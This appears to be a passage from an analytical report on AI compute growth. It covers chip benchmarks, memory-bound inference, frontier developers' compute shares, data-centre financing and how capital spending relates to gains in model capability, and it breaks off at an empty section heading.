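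In the MLPerf results, the newer Rubin chips finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03, so Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. Its rated performance is about 2.3 times the GB300's, and by Morgan Stanley's estimates a Rubin rack costs 1.95 times as much. At those prices, Rubin delivered no more training speed per dollar than the GB300 on this test.

Rubin's performance will probably improve, because engineers have had much less time to tune software for it than for the GB300. Hardwareluxx reports that software changes alone raised Nvidia's results by 20% to 85%, depending on the model, and AMD's by about 20%. Gains like these increase usable compute without new capital spending.

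### Why memory limits serving

Serving a model, or inference, has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store the results in a KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights and the cache from memory each time. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decoding mostly moves data.

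Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. The weights take up 500 GB, and the GPUs need about 0.87 milliseconds to read them at the rack's rated memory speed of 576 terabytes a second. Each time the GPUs read the weights, they produce a token for every user, so one read can serve one user or hundreds.

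Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For *B* users, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds, and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds. The rack can process one group's prompts while generating another's answers, so its speed is limited by whichever is slower, the arithmetic or the data movement.

| Users at once | Arithmetic | Moving data | Time arithmetic units are busy | Tokens per second |
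|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 s | 0.92 s | 16% | 109,000 |
| 400 | 0.60 s | 1.07 s | 56% | 374,000 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 1.30 s | 100% | 667,000 |
| 1,500 | 2.25 s | 1.62 s | 100% | 667,000 |

With 100 users, faster arithmetic would add nothing. With 1,500, faster memory would add nothing.

The table assumes that the hardware performs at its ratings, which it doesn't. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 runs from InferenceX, a benchmark that tests chips by running AI models on them (SemiAnalysis, *About InferenceX*). The model fit the results best with arithmetic at 65% of its rated speed and memory bandwidth at 30% of its rating. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time that GPUs spend exchanging data. With both corrections, and ignoring fixed delays, the rack would need about 4,500 users before arithmetic became the limit. Data movement therefore limits serving more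 often than it would if the hardware reached its ratings.

Epoch AI's uncorrected model overestimated measured throughput fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. For a full rack, the correction lowers the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second, about 63% of the theoretical figure. Usable capacity can thus range from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of what the ratings imply, depending on the setup and the load.

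Engineers have found ways around the memory limit. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass, which Epoch AI says raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. Amazon has built a separate chip for decoding, with fast on-chip memory. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon says its Ergo model generates up to 2,200 tokens a second with this chip, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone.

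### An index for agent workloads

Agents put even more strain on memory than ordinary chats do. At each of a coding agent's many steps, the model needs everything it has read and written so far. Peak operations per second are a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run, so Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic.

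The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the results, explains that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, the last major Hopper chip, although its 8-bit rating is only about 2.5 times as high.

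Part of the difference comes from the links that let 72 GPUs share one copy of a model. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1,130 GB. Loading a 500 GB model leaves about 79 GB per GPU for users' caches. A GB300 rack has 20,700 GB across its 72 GPUs, so loading the same model leaves about 280 GB per GPU. That is more than 3.5 times as much cache space per GPU, although memory per chip has only doubled. The GB300's support for 4-bit arithmetic also helps.

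Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the peak compute.

These figures are modelled and don't account for how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a newer model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate doesn't change. If only the B300 and GB300 fall short, which together make up 47% of the total, growth drops to about 3.5-fold, still well above 2.6-fold.

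Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions are growing more slowly than the stock. Epoch AI expects Rubin to have only 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU. With racks costing 1.95 times as much, a dollar would buy about 13% more capacity.

Nvidia's own figures are much higher. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, says Rubin increases agent throughput per watt more than tenfold, in line with the company's earlier claim. In June, Nvidia said a GB300 system could run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran that test, which measures agents per megawatt at set response speeds. The measure is useful where electricity is scarce, but the result, like Nvidia's other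 comparisons, depends heavily on the speed target.

### What the memory bill buys

Peak compute per dollar of hyperscaler capex may hardly have risen in 2026, partly because of memory prices. Agent capacity per dollar rose by about three-quarters in the year to the June quarter, as capex grew 87% while the agent capacity of newly sold chips grew 3.3-fold. The capex and capacity figures cover different buyers, and the capacity is modelled, but the gap between the two per-dollar results is too large for peak compute to be a good measure of what the money bought.

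Some of the memory in that bill lets a data centre run more agents. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill up the high-bandwidth memory, so operators move caches to ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives. When an agent resumes its task, the GPUs can fetch its cache instead of processing the whole conversation again. That processing, called prefill, takes two-thirds of the arithmetic in Epoch AI's example. *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026), from the storage company WEKA, points out that a GPU without enough memory can look fully busy while it recomputes the same tokens. WEKA sells products that address this problem, but the point is sound.

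### Whether demand is outgrowing capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI used its serving model to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumed that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs, served Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens a second per user. These GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

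Epoch AI found that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together was growing about tenfold. To estimate the level of demand, it looked at software engineers. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens each per day, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. If every developer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

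At these growth rates, the ratio of demand to capacity increases by a factor of 2.9 each year. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake capacity, counting from the end of 2025.

| Input per request | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Demand starts at 200 million | Demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 0.4 years |
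| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.8 years | Already ahead |

Including the rest of the world's chips would add about ten months to each figure, if those chips served models equally well. Setting aside chips for training would shorten the wait.

The high estimate of demand is hard to believe because it implies that about 14 million developers would each spend $300 a day, or $1.5 trillion a year in total. The $300 is the most that some Apple engineers may spend, not what they typically spend. The estimate based on Meta is more realistic, and it puts the shortage for typical coding requests around early 2029.

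Epoch AI's figure for long requests is probably too low, because it is calculated as if every request were a single exchange and the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. Agents reuse most of their context, as is assumed in the later index. With a well-managed cache, the same chips could serve many more agent requests.

The tenfold growth in demand is also uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens came from small models, and Epoch AI's calculation leaves out efficiency improvements, which let a smaller model do work that once needed a large one. Token use can't keep growing faster than capacity unless each token takes less compute to produce. Otherwise, prices rise or companies ration access. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had already cut usage limits at peak hours. A shortage of capacity for large models therefore seems likely, but the estimates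 are too rough to predict when it would begin.

### Retired and broken chips

Counting retired chips as part of the world's compute adds little to the total while sales grow quickly. If the compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, retired chips make up about 1% of all the compute ever sold. If chips last three years, the share is 6%.

Failures interrupt work more than they reduce the stock of chips. While training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and GPU problems caused more than half of them. The cluster still spent over 90% of its time on training.

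Retirement would matter more if spending stopped growing. If better chips alone then raised the compute sold each year by 32%, chips more than five years old would eventually make up about a quarter of total compute, and companies would have to spend part of their budgets replacing them.

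## How much of the new compute reaches frontier AI developers

The five AI developers with the most compute used between 38% and 47% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. Their compute roughly quadrupled that year while the world's tripled, so part of their growth came from taking a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's triples, the two companies will need half of the world's compute by mid-2029. They can't keep growing faster than the world total for much longer after that.

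### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Much of the capital spending behind their models therefore appears in other companies' accounts, mixed with spending for other purposes.

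Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its frontier AI division, Google DeepMind, probably had less than half of that. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of those chips run Google's Gemini models for business customers, and others are for outside companies to rent. The rest of Google's compute also has to support advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

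> 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Those two percentages are mostly guesswork, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented. Meta uses much of it to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users, with large models trained on thousands of GPUs. In early 2025, Meta said most of that year's capex would go to its core business rather than generative AI. It later moved more resources into its frontier division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Epoch AI thinks had about half of Meta's running chips by the end of 2025.

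### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it reported it in gigawatts of electrical power. It used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had recently sold. A GB200 provides about 1.75 times as much compute per watt as an H100, so OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power use.

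Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table compares OpenAI with the other four developers.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
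| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |
| Total | 1.47 million | 6.15 million | | 4.2× |

If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide, and the total for frontier AI developers is 38% of that. If chips take two quarters, the worldwide figure is lower and the developers' share is about 47%. The estimates for Google and Meta also fall, because they are based on chips bought, but the developers' total falls by a smaller percentage than the worldwide figure.

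The growth rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This method gives almost the same figure as the power-based estimate for the end of 2025, 1.64 million, but a higher one for the end of 2024, 506,000. By this method, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, hardly faster than the world's. Epoch AI trusts the power-based estimates more because estimating the compute available in December from a year's spending takes extra assumptions.

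Anthropic's estimated 5.7-fold growth in compute comes from comparing a 2024 estimate based on spending with a 2025 estimate based on power. The power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Anthropic's cloud spending grew only 2.7-fold in 2025. Still, the 2025 estimate has some independent support. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

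Figures for 2026 measure spending rather than compute. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's stock market filing shows similar growth, with compute and infrastructure costs rising 329% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026).

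Compute may have grown faster or slower than this spending. Newer chips give more compute per dollar, but rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026. If spending quadruples while an hour of the same compute costs 30% more, the buyer gets 3.1 times as much compute.

### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if the developer's share of that total rises. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing faster in this way, and that they could run out of room to increase their shares within a few years.

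OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to install. The table assumes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, close to the rates Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

| End of year | World compute (2025 = 100) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 2026 | 300 | 72 | 24% |
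| 2027 | 900 | 288 | 32% |
| 2028 | 2,700 | 1,152 | 43% |
| 2029 | 8,100 | 4,608 | 57% |
| 2030 | 24,300 | 18,432 | 76% |
| 2031 | 72,900 | 73,728 | 101% |

The share passes one half in mid-2029. By the end of 2031, the two companies would need more compute than exists, so their growth would have to slow to threefold or less before then.

The date when OpenAI and Anthropic would have half of the world's compute depends heavily on how much faster their compute grows than the world's. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach half in spring 2028. If their own growth also slows to threefold a year, they wouldn't get there until early 2033.

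They could also stop gaining share well before they reach one half, because other developers want the same chips. The five largest developers together started from 38%, so at the rates in the table they would pass one half around the end of 2026. Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining compute. Google and Meta won't readily give up the chips they use to select advertisements, since advertising brings in most of their revenue.

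### More spending, higher bids and better chips

Higher capital spending would let developers keep increasing their compute quickly with a constant share of new compute, but the spending required would soon become enormous. If chips give 32% more performance per dollar each year, spending must triple every year for compute to quadruple. Epoch AI suggests that AI capex could be about $1 trillion in 2027. Tripling it each year would bring it to $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

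In the analyst forecasts in Vanguard's chart, hyperscaler capex levels off at a little over $1 trillion. Suppose the compute sold grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and then follows these forecasts, with chips still improving by 32% a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic still quadrupled their compute every year, they would need 43% of the world's total at the end of 2027 and 97% a year later. On these forecasts, their growth would have to slow sharply in 2028.

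Developers can also outbid others for chips that already exist. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal moved that compute from SpaceX's own AI developers to Anthropic and required no new chips.

Bidding for existing chips can be expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, that is about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour. The SpaceX price may include other services, but it suggests that a developer that needs compute quickly can pay about three times as much for it.

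Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand exceeded its capacity, it had little choice but to buy short-term capacity. It spent $5 billion on this, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Such purchases make a developer's compute bill grow faster than its compute.

Better chips help every buyer, so they raise a developer's share of compute only if the developer gets them sooner than others do. But they also reduce the need for a larger share. With a typical mix of chips and an unchanged share, a developer could have run about 4.6 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier. Training would probably have gained less, because it depends more on arithmetic than serving does.

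### Training, research and serving

Developers use only a small part of their compute for the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released.

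For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock market filings. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations each model needed, the share of peak speed the chips probably achieved, and the chips' rental price. The results are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and its cost estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

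These percentages are shares of spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations, because engineers work hard to keep chips busy during those runs, whereas chips often sit idle during research while staff fix bugs or wait for results.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally more on final runs, since they can copy ideas that others have already tested. MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

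Most of the increase in OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to serving customers. Research and development cost about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion cloud bill in 2024, and about half of the $16.3 billion bill in 2025. Spending on research and development rose about 60%, while spending on serving customers more than quadrupled, from about $1.8 billion to about $8 billion. A developer's total compute can grow much faster than the part it uses to build new models.

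A company can also enlarge its final training runs without getting more compute. If it uses 10% of its research and development compute on final runs, it can double them by cutting other research by about a ninth. In 2024, final runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, so it could have made them much bigger by taking compute from other research or from serving customers.

### Whether the money will run out first

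Hyperscalers may soon be unable to pay for their data centres from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that their cash capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was reaching it, but Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028. The projection uses data through early 2026, and a different starting date for the trends moves the projected date by about a quarter either way.

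Once capex exceeds operating cash flow, companies must use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. If the same trends continue, operating cash flow would cover 72% of capex one year after that point and 52% after two years. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

A developer can expand without paying the full cost upfront, as Anthropic has done with its data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing them. About $34.5 billion pays for Google TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, rents them for Anthropic's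 use, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Broadcom supplies the TPUs and guarantees $30 billion of the TPU debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The difference in rates overstates the value of the guarantee, because the unguaranteed lenders are also last in line for repayment.

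Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It considers the deals a good test because Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the project, and lenders arranged much of the money before revenue surged. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the TPU financing, which makes up most of the total, closed in June 2026, after Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Most of that financing depends on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

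Anthropic's accounts support the conclusion better. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, yet it had just run short of compute and had to pay high prices for more. For Anthropic in 2026, chips in working data centres were scarcer than money.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital rather than compute is becoming the main bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out GPUs. These companies have to finance data centres without a hyperscaler's income, so they would feel a shortage of capital sooner than Google or Microsoft.

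Money could become a tighter limit for developers later in the decade. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all on compute and infrastructure. Its cash would cover the $70 billion due within a year, but the rest depends on future revenue or new investment. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue to nearly 60%. Digitec also reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects Anthropic to get a credit rating just below investment grade, which would make borrowing more expensive.

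Supplier guarantees may also be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the TPU deal, which covers a little over one gigawatt. On the same terms, guarantees for the 20 gigawatts Broadcom plans to help finance by the end of 2028 could approach $580 billion, more than eight times its latest quarterly AI chip revenue, annualized. The amount at risk falls as developers pay, but lenders will probably have to accept more deals without a guarantee, at rates closer to 8.5%.

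## How well spending predicts AI capability

Growth in hyperscalers' capital spending accounts for only about a tenth to a quarter of the yearly gain in AI training, if compute and algorithms count as separate sources of progress. The rest comes from better chips, a larger share of those chips going to each training run, and better algorithms and data. The effect of spending is probably larger than this estimate, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

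### From capital spending to better models

Forecasters who use capital spending to predict AI progress assume that more spending buys more compute. They also assume that more compute lets developers train bigger models and run more research experiments, and that this produces more capable AI.

Spending predicts compute only loosely, since compute per capex dollar more than doubled in 2024 and may hardly have risen in 2026. Compute is also becoming a weaker predictor of capability as companies use more of it to serve customers. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from infrastructure for running models to grow from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, and revenue from training infrastructure to grow from $127 billion to $336 billion. Training's share of the two would fall from 56% to 39%, so less of the average dollar would go toward developing the next model.

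The third premise is hard to test because capex, compute and benchmark scores have all risen together. Two series that climb steadily will correlate closely even if neither affects the other. Forecasts published in advance and cases where capex and compute diverged are better evidence.

According to Vanguard, growth in hyperscaler capex rose from 56% in 2024 to 87% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose at a steady 14 points a year. If capability responded to spending within a year, the index should have accelerated. The response may be slower, since chips bought in 2026 may not train a released model until 2027 or later. Higher prices also absorbed some of the money.

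A new training method affected the index more than any change in spending did. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since then, while models without this kind of reasoning gained only 6. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponded to about 9 index points for the older kind of model and 20 points for the frontier since September 2024.

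### What a year of progress consists of

Researchers combine compute and algorithms in a measure called effective compute. It is the compute used in training, multiplied by how much less compute a developer now needs to reach the same capability. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

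> compute's share of growth = log 5 ÷ (log 5 + log 3) ≈ 59%

If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead, compute's share falls to 47%.

Capital spending growth of 70% a year accounts for only about a third of the fivefold annual growth in training compute (log 1.7 ÷ log 5). Annual improvements of 45% in chip performance per dollar account for another 23%. The remaining 44%, equivalent to a doubling every year, comes from developers using a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer, and from cloud companies spending a larger share of their budgets on accelerators.

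| Efficiency gain a year | Share of growth from training compute | Share from capex growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 23% |
| 3× | 59% | 20% |
| 6× | 47% | 16% |
| 10× | 41% | 14% |
| 50× | 29% | 10% |

Capex will matter more once developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips. Without the extra doubling from that growing share, training compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, effective compute would then grow about 7-fold instead of 15-fold, and capex would supply 27% of the growth instead of 20%.

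*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors. These are 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment in hardware and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. On these figures, investment supplies 38% of the growth, nearly twice its share in the table.

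The gap comes from the growth rate they chose. They estimate that investment in computing hardware grew 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, but hyperscaler capex has grown 1.7-fold a year since 2023. Substituting 1.7 lowers investment's share of growth in effective compute to 26%. By their estimates, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year if budgets stopped rising.

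Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that effective compute isn't the same as capability. If each step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces one step a year. They leave open whether capability will grow that slowly or exponentially.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of efficiency gains differ so much that compute could account for anywhere from under a third to more than two-thirds of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different tests on a common scale, also compared individual models directly. It found yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but called this method quite unreliable.

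Researchers measure efficiency gains by looking for a newer model that matches an older one with less training compute. Gains also appear when compute is similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from cases like this that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year.

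The method fails when two models come out close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. A better explanation is that the two companies differed in skill or method, and that xAI used a lot of compute to make up for the difference.

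Inefficiently trained models may inflate the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. Later developers could match them with far less compute without having discovered much.

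Several estimates fall between threefold and fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is partly a coincidence, because one measures the cost of running models and the other two concern training. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

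### Why compute deserves some of the credit for efficiency

Researchers sometimes count a gain as efficiency when they have left out some of the compute behind it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist.

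An existing algorithm can also save more compute as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

The paper estimates that efficiency at the scale of 2023 frontier models improved about 3,400-fold in a decade, or 2.2-fold a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the decade may have been 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. The switch to Transformers accounted for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. So developers got much of their efficiency by spending money to scale up Transformers, an old idea. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and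 the frontier estimate extrapolates about 100,000-fold beyond that.

Spending on better data improves models but doesn't count as capital spending. Epoch AI thinks most of the recent efficiency gains came from data that developers filtered, generated or paid experts to write. Surge AI, which sells training data, reportedly had over $1 billion in revenue. Spending on data could explain why, as Epoch AI reports, models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

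### A model in which compute drives everything

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what would happen if better algorithms depended entirely on compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the agent succeeds at 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

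The model starts from the idea that time horizon depends on effective compute:

> growth in time horizon = *s* × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

These are logarithmic growth rates, and *s* is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

They then assume that algorithms improve only when researchers run experiments, and that improvements get harder to find over time. After an adjustment that takes months, this gives a simple long-run rule:

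> growth in efficiency = *r* × growth in experimental compute

If a developer keeps the same split between training and experiments, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate. The two equations then combine:

> growth in time horizon = *s* × (1 + *r*) × growth in compute

With *s* and *r* fixed, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year, it would double every 14 months when compute grows twofold a year, which is half as fast in logarithms. Compute accounts for all of the progress here, compared with 59% in the earlier accounting, because it also produces the better algorithms.

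Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how efficiently they ran. They found that compute and time horizon both grew at steady and almost identical rates.

They checked this against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. If *s* is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give parallel straight lines. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. Adjusting for how well each developer balanced model size and training data raised that to 95%. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened slightly for the largest models.

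The check supports only the first equation, because a model in which algorithms improved independently of compute could pass it just as easily.

### How long the delays could be

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations per dollar would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its usual pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The table compares this projection with a continuation of the old trend.

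| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | About 2 years later |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |
| Week-long tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after 2028. The last row assumes that the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real and lets *s* fall as compute grows. A small change in the shape of the curve turns a two-year delay into seven years, so the length of the delays is much less certain than the conclusion that milestones will come later.

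Adding human researchers changes little. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Using AI for research could change the result more, because the model rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce compute. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on coding agents about every month. If agents help researchers get more from each experiment, efficiency could improve faster than the compute for experiments grows.

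Some evidence suggests that compute would still hold them back. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which included some small experiments and found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This supports the assumption behind the model, but it is weaker evidence about gains from better data, which developers may be able to get without such large experiments.

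### What happened after the forecast

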